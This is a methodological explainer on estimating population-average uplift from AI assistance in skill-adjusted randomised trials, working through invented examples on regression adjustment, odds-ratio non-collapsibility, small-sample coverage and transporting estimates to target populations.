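# Population-average uplift from AI assistance in skill-adjusted randomised trials

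## Uplift, baseline skill and the average over a population

A human uplift study measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers assign participants, usually at random, to do the same task with or without AI. The uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups. Such studies have covered laboratory biology, computer security, programming, legal work and customer service. The recent ones mostly concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

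A study usually reports its result as a single average over its participants, which hides differences between them because AI does not help everyone equally. Someone who can already do the task has little room to improve, and someone who knows nothing about the subject may not be able to use the help. Many studies therefore record each participant's skill before the experiment starts. Researchers can then work out the average uplift for a group with a known mix of skill and consider whether that group is the one of interest.

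In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 researchers with experience of running these studies, call "uplift" a misnomer because it implies an improvement, which not every study finds. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, prefers the neutral "treatment effect". For averaging, it is best to define uplift as the outcome with AI minus the outcome without it, in percentage points, which can be negative.

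An uplift figure is always relative to whatever the group without AI had, which may still include other tools. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), the comparison is with a "status quo" such as an internet search. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noted that programmers already had editors that completed their lines before Copilot, an AI programming assistant, arrived.

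### Why laboratories and governments run them

Developers test their models heavily, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. This did not show whether a beginner with o3's help could carry out laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. Red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful output, leaves much the same gap. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these exercises stop once the harmful text appears, without testing whether a user could have acted on it or whether a search engine would have been as useful.

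Some developers' safety policies depend on this comparison. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, quotes its definition of a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar threshold for people with "basic technical backgrounds", and gave undergraduate science and engineering degrees as an example. Because both thresholds specify a kind of person as well as a kind of help, even a well-run study of some other kind of person cannot by itself settle whether a model has crossed one.

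The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to evaluate their models for each serious risk they identify. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists human uplift studies among the ways to do so. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) commissioned a trial of AI in hacking exercises. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues explain in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) that the reason was a gap in understanding how the growing risk varies with attackers' skill, particularly below expert level. UK AISI has also piloted a study aimed at a representative sample of the UK workforce, as a step towards estimating AI's effect on the whole economy.

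### What random assignment secures

An easier method would be to compare people who use AI with people who do not, but the two groups may differ to begin with. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants could ask for AI help in the middle phase and then had to work alone. Working alone, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The help may have dulled their skills, but it is also possible that weaker solvers asked more often, because the researchers randomised the cost of asking and let participants choose whether to ask.

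When a trial assigns people to arms (its groups) at random, the arms differ in skill, motivation, familiarity with chatbots and unmeasured traits only by chance. These differences tend to shrink as the trial gets larger.

*Extending inferences from randomized participants to all eligible individuals* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out the conditions for this argument. For instance, everyone must have had some chance of being assigned to either arm, and "with AI" must mean the same thing for everyone in that arm, or vary only in ways that do not matter. Keeping the treatment fixed is hard with AI. The researchers who spoke to Paskov and colleagues described models changing mid-study without notice, and worried about people in the no-AI arm using AI anyway.

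Randomisation determines only who gets access to the AI. Some people with access hardly use it, so comparing the arms as assigned gives the average effect of offering AI, which can differ considerably from the effect of using it.

### Two outcomes for each person

Statisticians describe the problem with a pair of numbers for each participant. Write $Y_i(1)$ for the result that person $i$ would get with AI, and $Y_i(0)$ for the result the same person would get without it. These are the person's potential outcomes, and that person's uplift is

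$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0).$$

On a pass-or-fail task, each outcome is 1 or 0. A person's uplift is then 1 if AI turns a failure into a success, −1 if it turns a success into a failure, and 0 if it makes no difference. Researchers can observe only one of a person's two outcomes, with AI or without it. For a participant in the AI arm, they observe $Y_i(1)$ but not what the participant would have done alone. Having the participant repeat the task without AI does not solve this, because they have already practised by the second attempt.

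Averages escape, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i = \overline{Y(1)} - \overline{Y(0)}.$$

The AI arm is a random draw from all $n$ participants, so its success rate estimates the first term on the right. The other arm's success rate estimates the second. Researchers can therefore estimate the average uplift over the sample well, although they can never observe it. *Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests* (2023) makes this point about experiments on an educational website.

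### An invented trial

Suppose 200 people attempt a pass-or-fail task and we know how each skill group would do with and without AI assistance, which nobody can know in practice.

| Baseline skill | People | Share of sample | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Middle | 60 | 30% | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| High | 40 | 20% | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
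| Everyone | 200 | 100% | 26% | 41.5% | 15.5 points |

To get the average uplift, multiply each group's uplift by its share of the sample and add:

(0.5 × 20) + (0.3 × 15) + (0.2 × 5) = 10 + 4.5 + 1 = 15.5 points.

Counting the people who succeed gives the same answer. If all 200 worked without AI, 10 + 18 + 24 = 52 would succeed. If all 200 had AI, 30 + 27 + 26 = 83 would. The difference is 31 people, or 15.5% of the 200. The low-skill half accounts for 20 of those 31, almost two-thirds.

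In a real trial with 100 people in each arm, the expected number of successes would be 41 or 42 with AI assistance and 26 without it. Both counts would vary by chance, though a regression that includes skill can remove some of this noise.

Even if we knew the success rates in the table exactly, we could not tell how many people AI helps and how many it harms. Among the 100 low-skill people, success rises from 10% to 30%. Perhaps AI helps 20 people succeed who would have failed alone, and harms none. Or perhaps it helps 30 such people but causes all 10 who would have succeeded alone to fail. Either way, the success rates are the same and the uplift is 20 points.

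Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, rather than the difference. The ratio has no units, so it can be compared between tasks. If nobody can do the task unaided, the ratio becomes infinite, and they treat this as a warning that AI has created a new capability. However, the average of several groups' ratios can differ from the ratio for the whole sample. The three groups in the table have ratios of 3, 1.5 and about 1.08, which average to 2.17 when weighted by share, while the ratio for the whole sample is 41.5 over 26, or 1.6. The difference in percentage points is 15.5 whether it is averaged over the groups or calculated for the whole sample.

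### Measuring skill, and when

Everything in the table depends on sorting people into its rows, and the most direct way to do that is to test them. In the design of *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), participants take a baseline assessment before some are randomly assigned AI for a course of self-study. The logic-puzzle experiment also began with an unaided round for everyone. A test on the task itself measures the relevant skill most closely, but it takes up participants' time and gives them practice.

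Years of experience, degrees and grades are easier to collect but less informative. Among students without AI in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a college grade average one standard deviation higher predicted a test score only about 0.22 standard deviations higher. Self-ratings are easier still to collect, but they may be unreliable. In the same experiment, access to AI raised students' test scores by 0.28 standard deviations without raising their own assessment of what they knew. That finding concerns knowledge after a lesson, but people who misjudge that may well also misjudge their skill before a trial.

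Uplift also depends on skill with AI. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice who had never used generative AI would probably get little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. In statistics, a characteristic on which the size of an effect depends is called an effect modifier. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* names AI literacy and subject expertise as the strongest effect modifiers to expect.

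The same guidelines call for collecting this information before the random draw, because later collection introduces bias. In the invented trial, for example, each arm might start with 50 low-skill, 30 middle-skill and 20 high-skill people. If the researchers give the skill test at the end of the day instead of the beginning, 20 of the low-skill people in the AI arm may by then have learned enough from the AI to score as middle-skill, while nobody in the other arm has changed level.

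The AI arm's "middle" group now has 50 people: 30 who succeed 45% of the time, and 20 newcomers who we assume succeed at the low group's rate of 30%. Their combined success rate is 39%. The other arm's middle group still succeeds 30% of the time, so the middle group's uplift is 9 points instead of 15. The shares across all 200 people have also changed, to 40% low, 40% middle and 20% high. The average uplift is now (0.4 × 20) + (0.4 × 9) + (0.2 × 5) = 12.6 points, even though nobody's result on the task has changed.

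Self-reports of skill collected after the task can also be inaccurate, because someone who has just struggled through it without AI may rate their skill lower than they would have beforehand.

### Whose average?

With skill measured properly, the average uplift across the 200 people randomised in the trial is 15.5 points. Random assignment supports this claim only for those 200 people. Readers of a published figure often want a wider claim, and they may mean either of two things by it.

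The 15.5 is the average uplift among people who took part in the invented trial, and it may be mistaken for the average over everyone eligible. In a heart-surgery trial that Dahabreh and colleagues reanalysed, 2,099 patients were eligible, 780 agreed to be randomised and 1,319 refused. Write $S = 1$ for a person who took part. The average over participants is $E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid S = 1]$ and the average over all eligible people is $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$. The two can differ when participants and refusers differ in some effect modifier. If busy, highly skilled people ignored the invitation to the invented trial, they make up a larger share of the eligible group than of the sample, and the eligible group's average uplift is below 15.5.

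Readers may instead have in mind a target population, the people a decision is about, whether or not they could have joined the trial. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) defines it as the population "where the intervention will be deployed". For a labour ministry, that might be every office worker in the country. For a developer worried about misuse, it is people with harmful intentions, whom no researcher can recruit, so students or professionals stand in for them. Cost can also force a substitution. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

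The sample and population averages agree if AI helps everybody equally, or if the sample has the same mix of effect modifiers as the population. A random draw from the target population would tend to produce that mix, but as *Leveraging Population Outcomes to Improve the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2021) notes, most experiments do not recruit that way. In the 16 uplift studies that came up in the interviews, which had a median of 110 participants, researchers instead recruited mainly through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

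Half of the people in the invented trial have low skill because of who answered the invitation, so the 15.5-point average describes the 200 participants and may not describe any other population. A developer concerned about novices would want the 20 points in the first row of the table, while an employer of experienced staff would want the 5 points in the third. A ministry would need the shares of low, middle and high skill in its population, which the trial did not measure.

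## Averaging over the people who took part in the trial

Random assignment rarely divides a skill group exactly in half. The invented trial has 100 low-skill people, and draws that put 46 or 54 of them in the AI arm are common. Now suppose a much more lopsided draw, of a kind that turns up less than once in a hundred trials. The AI arm gets 60 people of low skill, 25 of middle skill and 15 of high skill, which leaves 40, 35 and 25 for the control arm, the one without AI. If every group succeeds at exactly the rates assumed earlier, the successes add up as follows:

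AI arm: (60 × 0.30) + (25 × 0.45) + (15 × 0.65) = 18 + 11.25 + 9.75 = 39

Control arm: (40 × 0.10) + (35 × 0.30) + (25 × 0.60) = 4 + 10.5 + 15 = 29.5

Each arm has 100 people, so the raw difference is 39% minus 29.5%, or 9.5 points. The true average is 15.5 points. The raw difference is too low because the AI arm happened to get more of the people who find the task hard, even though AI helps each group as much as it did before. Such errors cancel out over all possible draws, but a research team makes only one. *G-computation for increasing performances of clinical trials with individual randomization* (de Keizer, Porcher and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "near-confounders" for traits that predict the outcome and differ between the arms by chance.

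### Predicting everyone's result twice

Standardisation corrects the imbalance by estimating how the whole sample would have done with AI, and how the same people would have done without it. It takes four steps:

1. Fit a regression of the outcome on AI access, baseline skill and the product of the two (their interaction).
2. Use the regression to predict every participant's outcome with AI, whichever arm they were in.
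3. Predict every participant's outcome again, this time without AI.
4. Subtract the second prediction from the first for each person, and average the differences.

For a pass-or-fail task, researchers usually choose logistic regression, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\beta_0+\beta_A A_i+\beta_X X_i+\beta_{AX}A_iX_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is person $i$'s probability of success, $A_i$ is 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm, and $X_i$ is baseline skill. The $\beta$s are coefficients estimated from the data, and $\beta_{AX}$ lets the effect of AI vary with skill. When skill comes in three groups, two yes-or-no variables replace $X_i$, each with its own coefficients.

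Write $\hat m(1,X_i)$ for the predicted outcome with AI of a person with skill $X_i$, and $\hat m(0,X_i)$ for the predicted outcome without it. The difference between the two is that person's predicted uplift, $\hat\tau_i$. With $n$ participants in the two arms together, the standardised uplift $\hat\tau$ is the average of these differences:

$$\hat\tau_i=\hat m(1,X_i)-\hat m(0,X_i),\qquad \hat\tau=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\tau_i.$$

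In the lopsided trial, this regression reproduces each group's success rate in each arm, so the predictions are the same rates as before. The averages now run over all 200 people:

With AI: [(100 × 0.30) + (60 × 0.45) + (40 × 0.65)] / 200 = 83 / 200 = 41.5%

Without AI: [(100 × 0.10) + (60 × 0.30) + (40 × 0.60)] / 200 = 52 / 200 = 26%

The difference is 15.5 points. The raw comparison weighted each arm's success rates by that arm's own skill mix, whereas here both sets of rates are weighted by the mix of the full sample. The answer is exactly right only because we assumed that every group hit its true rate. In a real trial, chance variation in how the people in each cell performed would affect the predictions, and the prediction of how all 40 high-skill people would do with AI would rest on only the 15 in the AI arm.

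The FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), guidance from the US medicines regulator, describes nearly the same method for drug trials. The method averages the two sets of predictions separately, so a researcher can then report the difference between the averages, their ratio or an odds ratio. It does not require an interaction term.

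### When the regression is wrong

Random assignment does not make a logistic curve the right description of how skill relates to success. Freedman (2008), in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression*, concluded that logistic regression is not generally consistent even in a randomised experiment, so its estimates may not approach the intended quantity as the trial grows.

The standardised average is safer than the coefficients it comes from. Software normally fits a logistic regression by maximum likelihood, choosing the coefficients under which the observed results are most probable. As long as the regression has an intercept and a term for AI access, this forces two sums to zero:

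$$\sum_{i:\,A_i=1}\{Y_i-\hat m(1,X_i)\}=0,\qquad \sum_{i:\,A_i=0}\{Y_i-\hat m(0,X_i)\}=0.$$

Each term is a residual, the difference between a person's outcome ($Y_i$) and the predicted probability for that person. If 39 of the 100 people in the AI arm succeed, the predicted probabilities for all 100 average exactly 39%, even if the curve fits individual people badly.

The average also includes with-AI predictions for the control arm, which we can't check against observed results. But random assignment gives both arms the same mix of skill, apart from chance, so the same formula gives both arms the same average prediction, again apart from chance. As the trial grows, the control arm's average with-AI prediction therefore approaches the AI arm's success rate. The same argument holds for the predictions without AI, so the standardised uplift approaches the true average whatever the shape of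 the curve.

The average uplift can be right even when the regression is wrong about every group. Suppose we deliberately leave the interaction out of the regression for the invented trial with evenly split arms. The model then has AI multiplying the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor in every group, which is false here. The predicted uplifts for low, middle and high skill are about 12.5, 18.5 and 18.5 points, when the true uplifts are 20, 15 and 5. The low-skill group has the smallest predicted uplift but the largest true one. The predicted average is still (0.5 × 12.5) + (0.3 × 18.5) + (0.2 × 18.5) = 15.5 points, which matches the true average. The same regression also gives about 15.5 in the lopsided trial.

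Zhang, Liu and Chu (2025), in *Bias reduction in g-computation for covariate adjustment in randomized clinical trials*, call the zero-sum property "prediction unbiasedness" and cite Freedman's paper for the protection this property gives the standardised average. Ordinary linear regression also has the property. For counts, such as the number of steps a participant completes, the FDA guidance points to a robust method Rosenblum and van der Laan published in 2010.

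Researchers sometimes stabilise estimates from a small trial with versions of logistic regression that shrink the coefficients. Alene, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt (2026) warn in *On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials* that these versions can break the zero sums, which removes the protection, and they add a further fitting step to restore them. The protection also covers only the people randomised. Remiro-Azócar, Heath and Baio (2023) stress in *Model-based standardization using multiple imputation* that the regression itself has to be right when averaging over anybody else. A regression that had the three skill groups in the wrong order would then seriously distort the estimated uplift.

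### How much precision skill adds

Standardising improves precision because the imbalance in skill differs from draw to draw, which makes the raw difference vary more than the standardised one.

Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, explains regression adjustment with a problem from survey sampling. A researcher wanted to know the average area of a plant's leaves. Weighing a leaf is quick but measuring its area is slow, so the researcher weighed every leaf and measured the area of only a few. If those few are lighter than the average leaf, their average area is probably too small as well, and a regression of area on weight gives the size of the correction. In a trial, each arm corresponds to the few leaves whose area was measured, and baseline skill, which the researchers know for every participant, corresponds to weight.

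For a continuous outcome, such as a score out of 100, the gain depends on the correlation $r$ between skill and outcome within each arm. Skill accounts for a share $r^2$ of the variance in scores, which leaves

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau)\approx(1-r^2)\,\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of scores within an arm, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of people with and without AI. A correlation of 0.5 removes 0.25, a quarter of the variance. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, falls by 13%. Without a skill measure, the researchers would need a third more participants to do as well.

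Adjusting for weaker measures of skill adds little precision. If the link between college grades and test scores in the learning experiment described earlier (0.22) is read as a correlation, adjusting for grades would remove about 5% of the variance. Adjustment also tends to help less with pass-or-fail outcomes, because even a person whose skill is known exactly may pass or fail. In the invented trial with evenly split arms, adjusting for skill removes about an eighth of the variance and lowers the standard error from 6.6 points to 6.2. A 95% confidence interval would still run from about 3 to 28 points.

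de Keizer and colleagues report much larger savings. In their simulated trials of 60 to 200 people, standardisation with penalised regression (which shrinks weak coefficients towards zero) cut the number of participants needed by 17% to 54%. However, the characteristics in those simulations predicted the outcome strongly. When the researchers weakened the predictors, the saving turned into a loss, and it came back only after they removed the interactions and flexible curves from the regression. A trial with a mediocre skill test is probably better off with a plain regression.

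According to Lin, Freedman showed in 2008 that linear adjustment can make the estimate from a large trial less precise, that the conventional standard error can be wrong, and that the adjusted estimate from a small trial has some bias. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) quotes Freedman's statement that "almost anything can happen" and advises care.

Lin replies that in large samples the problem comes mainly from leaving out the interaction between skill and treatment. A linear regression without it uses a single slope for both arms, which may be too steep for one and too shallow for the other. These errors cancel in a two-arm trial with equal numbers in each arm, but not when the numbers are unequal, and adjusting for skill can then make the estimate less precise. Including an interaction with treatment for every skill measure gives each arm its own slope. Lin proves that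 the adjusted estimate is then at least as precise as the raw difference in large samples, even if the true relationship is not a straight line. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) presents this result as a special case of a wider family of adjustments that need not be linear.

The interaction therefore makes little difference to the average uplift in a trial with two equal arms. It matters more when most people are in the AI arm, or when estimating the uplift of each skill group. The FDA guidance accepts linear regression without interactions. When the arms are unequal, it recommends standard errors that do not depend on the model being right (usually the Huber–White "sandwich").

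Lin still sees good reasons to prefer the raw difference, because anyone can check it and researchers can't try several regressions and keep the most flattering one. To prevent that kind of selection in adjusted analyses, the FDA asks companies to specify the whole procedure before they see which arm did better. Researchers can also balance skill when they assign people to arms. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* recommends stratified assignment, in which they randomise separately within each skill group. In the invented trial, this would guarantee that each arm had 50, 30 and 20 people from the three skill groups, ruling out the lopsided draw.

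### Why an adjusted odds ratio is not an average

Many papers skip the averaging and report the coefficient on treatment from a logistic regression, usually as an odds ratio, which is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it. This ratio describes people who share the same skill level, although it can look like a summary for the whole sample.

Suppose a sample has two groups of equal size. Unaided, 10% of the weaker group and 60% of the stronger group succeed, and the odds ratio for AI assistance is 4 in both. With assistance, the odds of success rise from 0.11 to 0.44 in the weaker group, a success rate of 30.8%, and from 1.5 to 6 in the stronger group, a success rate of 85.7%.

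| Group | Share of sample | Success without AI | Success with AI | Odds ratio | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50% | 10% | 30.8% | 4 | 20.8 points |
| Stronger | 50% | 60% | 85.7% | 4 | 25.7 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 35% | 58.2% | 2.6 | 23.2 points |

The last row uses the average success rates. The odds are 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 without AI and 0.582/0.418 = 1.39 with it, so the overall odds ratio is about 2.6. This can't be a weighted average of the two separate odds ratios, because both are 4. The overall uplift of 23.2, however, is the plain average of 20.8 and 25.7.

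Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible for this reason. The gap remains even in a perfectly randomised trial of a million people, because it doesn't come from chance or bias. The FDA guidance gives an invented drug trial in which the odds ratio is 8.0 both for patients with a certain biomarker and for those without it, but 4.8 overall. The guidance classes the ratio of success rates, by contrast, as collapsible. In the original invented trial, averaging the three groups' ratios, weighted by the number of people in each who would succeed unaided (10, 18 and 24), gives the overall ratio of 1.6.

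The odds ratio therefore depends on which other variables the regression includes. Two teams could analyse the same trial, one adjusting for a skill test and the other not, and get odds ratios of 4 and 2.6 without either making a mistake. Comparing odds ratios across uplift studies that measured skill differently can therefore mislead. If both teams instead averaged their predictions over the trial's participants, each would report an uplift of about 23 percentage points.

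People often ask whether AI helps weaker people more. In the same table, the odds ratio is 4 in both groups, so there is no interaction on the odds scale, but the stronger group gains about 5 percentage points more. If AI had instead added 20 points to both groups, taking them to 30% and 80%, the odds ratios would have been 3.9 and 2.7, and a logistic regression would have shown the weaker group benefiting more. When groups start from different success rates and AI has some effect, equal effects on one scale are nearly always unequal on another. "No significant interaction" in a logistic regression is therefore not evidence that everybody gains the same number of points. Percentage points are the relevant scale for a decision that depends on how many more people could do something.

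### Small trials

The guarantees above hold for large samples, but uplift studies are usually small. Several teams have simulated trials of 30 to 200 people, where they know the true effect and can count how often the method goes wrong. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect in 95% of repeated trials, and the percentage of trials in which it actually does is called its coverage.

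Alene and colleagues varied the number of baseline characteristics (covariates) in the regression. For a pass-or-fail outcome, ordinary standardisation had the following coverage:

| Participants | Covariates equal to 5% of participants | 20% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94% | 89% | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 92% | 85% | 67% | 39% |
| 200 | 94% | 84% | 60% | 25% |

The estimates were more reliable than the intervals. Their average error was about a point or less up to the 40% column, but in the 70% column they were 3 to 4 points too low, a large error when the true effect is about 11 points.

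The intervals fail because the regression is tested on the same people it was fitted to. With 40 covariates and 100 participants, the fitted curve follows each person's result too closely, so the residuals and the standard error come out too small. Cross-fitting addresses this by predicting each person's outcome from a regression fitted to other people. It brought coverage to between 92% and 95% in trials of 200, but coverage was still too low in trials of 50. A related method that leaves out one person at a time performed best, with coverage of roughly 92% to 97% throughout.

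Having few successes did little harm by itself. In one set of simulations with 124 people, the outcome occurred in only 6% of one arm and 15% of the other, but ordinary standardisation still had coverage of 93.5% with six covariates and 91% with twelve.

Alene and colleagues also reanalysed a real trial of a breathing device for sleep apnoea, with 124 patients. Before adjustment, the share of patients with high blood pressure was 21 percentage points lower with the device. Adjusting for six characteristics reduced the difference to 10 points, with an interval 22 points wide. Adjusting for 67 reduced it to 7 points, with an interval only 10 points wide, but judging by the simulations, most of that apparent precision is false. An uplift study of 100 people can safely adjust for one good skill score, but not for every item in a long background questionnaire.

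Adjusting for even two covariates can make standardisation unreliable if the trial is small enough. In *Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials*, Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of standardisation on simulated trials of 30 to 150 people, with a 20% success rate in the control arm and 50,000 trials per scenario. With 30 people, several common versions produced too many false positives. With 120, most had a false-positive rate close to the intended 5%. Five of the versions fit the same logistic regression but estimate uncertainty differently, while the sixth fits a penalised regression. One of the five, by Liu and Xi, had coverage very near 95% when there was a true effect, but it missed more real effects in the smallest trials.

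The more general problem was that the methods often missed real effects. When the treatment added 15 points, about as much as AI did in the invented trial, they detected the effect about 10% of the time with 30 people and 60% of the time with 150. A null result from an uplift study of that size is weak evidence that the uplift is zero, whether or not the study adjusts for skill.

Schnuerch and colleagues also found separation in up to about 30% of the smallest simulated trials. Separation occurs when some characteristic perfectly divides the successes from the failures, which makes the best-fitting coefficient infinite. This has little effect on the average if the characteristic is a skill measure. But if it is treatment itself, as when nobody without AI succeeds, every method gives an extreme estimate, and dropping the skill measure does not help.

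Zhang and colleagues encountered separation in a trial of two schedules for coming off buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. In a subgroup of 48 patients, a logistic regression with one covariate gave that covariate an implausibly large coefficient of −18.68. Firth's correction, a standard repair, adds a penalty that keeps the coefficients finite. In their simulations of 60 to 180 people, it improved the coverage of intervals for the difference in success rates but made the treatment look less effective than it was. They devised a further adjustment that removes most of this bias. In the subgroup, this method gave a difference of 22.7 points, with an interval from −3.4 to 48.9. The unadjusted difference was 23.8 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 51.1, which is about 2 points wider.

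Schnuerch and colleagues suspect that some of the trouble with intervals comes from confusion over whose average they describe. Some standard errors treat the participants' skill mix as fixed, which suits a statement about the participants alone. Others treat the participants as a random draw from a larger population and add a term for chance variation in who was drawn. The choice doesn't change the estimate. In the invented trial the extra term is negligible, raising the standard error from 6.17 points to 6.18, but it grows when uplift varies more with skill. The term accounts only for chance in a random draw, but most uplift studies recruit volunteers.

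## Averaging over people who did not take part

If researchers know the skill mix of the population a decision concerns, they can keep the regression from the trial and change only whose predictions they average. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, a tutorial on the method, write the calculation as

$$E[Y(a)\mid S=0]=E\{\,E[Y\mid X,\,A=a,\,S=1]\,\mid\,S=0\,\}.$$

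As before, $S=1$ marks trial participants. Now $S=0$ marks people in the target population, and $a$ is 1 with AI and 0 without it. The inner average is the success rate of participants with skill $X$ in one arm, which the trial regression estimates. The outer average runs over the skills of the target population. When skill comes in groups and a share $q_x$ of the target belongs to group $x$, the transported uplift is

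$$\hat\tau_{\text{target}}=\sum_x q_x\{\hat m(1,x)-\hat m(0,x)\}.$$

The formula requires knowing how skilled the people in the target population are, but they don't have to attempt the task. The table applies the formula to the invented trial and two target populations, one mostly novices and the other mostly skilled people.

| Population | Low, middle, high skill | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift | Ratio |
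|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial sample | 50%, 30%, 20% | 26% | 41.5% | 15.5 points | 1.6 |
| Novice target | 90%, 8%, 2% | 12.6% | 31.9% | 19.3 points | 2.5 |
| Skilled target | 10%, 30%, 60% | 46% | 55.5% | 9.5 points | 1.2 |

For the novice target, the sum is (0.9 × 20) + (0.08 × 15) + (0.02 × 5) = 19.3 points. The three averages differ only because the populations have different mixes of skill levels.

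Transporting a trial's estimate to another population usually makes it less precise. With 100 people in each arm, split evenly by skill, the standard error is 6.2 points for the sample's own average, 7.0 for the novice target and 9.9 for the skilled target. The skilled target's average depends mostly on the 20 high-skill participants in each arm, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to 29 points.

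### What has to be true

Within a randomised trial, adjusting for baseline characteristics is "virtually assumption-free", in the words of Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions*, because random assignment has already made the arms comparable. Nothing similar makes the participants comparable to a target population. Besides a sound trial, a transported average needs four things:

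- The measured characteristics capture every effect modifier that differs between the sample and the target.
- Every kind of person in the target also appears in the trial (overlap).
- The AI system, the task and the control condition are the same in both places.
- The regression is right for the kinds of people who make up the target.

### A modifier nobody measured

The low-skill group's uplift of 20 points could be an average of different uplifts. Suppose half of the low-skill participants use AI tools often and gain 30 points, while the other half rarely use them and gain 10, and the researchers did not ask about AI use. In the novice target, only 10% of the low-skill people are frequent users, so their average uplift as a group is (0.1 × 30) + (0.9 × 10) = 12 points. The average for the whole target is then (0.9 × 12) + 1.2 + 0.1 = 12.1 points, but the transport formula still gives 19.3.

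The researchers measured skill perfectly and adjusted for it correctly, but their estimate was still wrong by more than 7 points. A larger trial would only narrow the interval around 19.3. They also could not find the error in their data, because 20 points is the correct uplift for the low-skill people who took part. The error seems likely in practice, since a study of AI may well attract people who already like using it.

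An unmeasured modifier does not bias the estimate for the target population if, at each skill level, it is equally common in the sample and the target. Dahabreh and colleagues call this condition strong and untestable in their tutorial, so researchers have to argue for it from what they know about the subject.

### People missing from the trial

Suppose 30% of a target population are experts of a kind absent from the trial, and the other 70% have the same skill mix as the sample. The experts succeed 80% of the time unaided. If AI does not lower their success rate, it can raise it by at most 20 points, so the average uplift lies between

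(0.7 × 15.5) + (0.3 × 0) = 10.85 points

and

(0.7 × 15.5) + (0.3 × 20) = 16.85 points.

This 6-point range would remain however large the trial was, if no experts took part. It also depends on our assumptions about experts. If AI could harm their performance, for instance by leading them away from a method that works, the lower limit falls to −13.15. If their unaided success rate is also unknown, the limits are −19.15 and 40.85.

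In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) describe bounds of this type and compare them with methods that give a single estimate. Their example is a trial in which text messages offered either home testing kits for sexually transmitted infections or a walk-in test. They deleted the women from the trial data, then tried to estimate the effect in a simulated clinic population that was 57% women. Because the original trial had included women, they knew roughly what the answer should be.

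One option was to estimate the effect for the clinic's men only, which leaves the clinic with no guidance about its women. Another was to drop gender from the analysis, which assumes that the kits work equally well for both. Both options overstated the benefit when used to estimate the effect for the whole clinic, because the kits worked better for men. The third option was to add outside information about how women differ. With accurate information, this nearly reproduced the estimate from the full trial, though less precisely. It led to an overestimate when the information had the direction of the difference wrong. Zivich and colleagues still favour this option, because leaving out the missing group also assumes something about it, namely that it does not differ at all.

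A gap is easy to miss when skill is a continuous score, because a regression will give a prediction for a score of 95 even if no participant scored above 70. Gaps can also occur for particular combinations of characteristics. In the opioid-treatment application of *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025), the trial lacked overlap for Hispanic women with a history of both amphetamine and benzodiazepine use. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) notes that estimates can also depend heavily on the regression where there are only a few participants.

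Not every difference in eligibility matters. Confining a trial to one city, for example, is harmless if location has no bearing on the outcome after adjusting for the other characteristics.

### The same AI, the same task, the same alternative

In *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018) assume, among other things, that a treatment works in the target population's setting as it did in the trial's. An uplift trial might give participants a tutorial, a paid account and three uninterrupted hours, but an ordinary user may have none of these. People may also work differently because researchers are watching them. The comparison also changes if the control arm had a plain search engine but people in the target population would, without the assistant, use one that writes its own answers.

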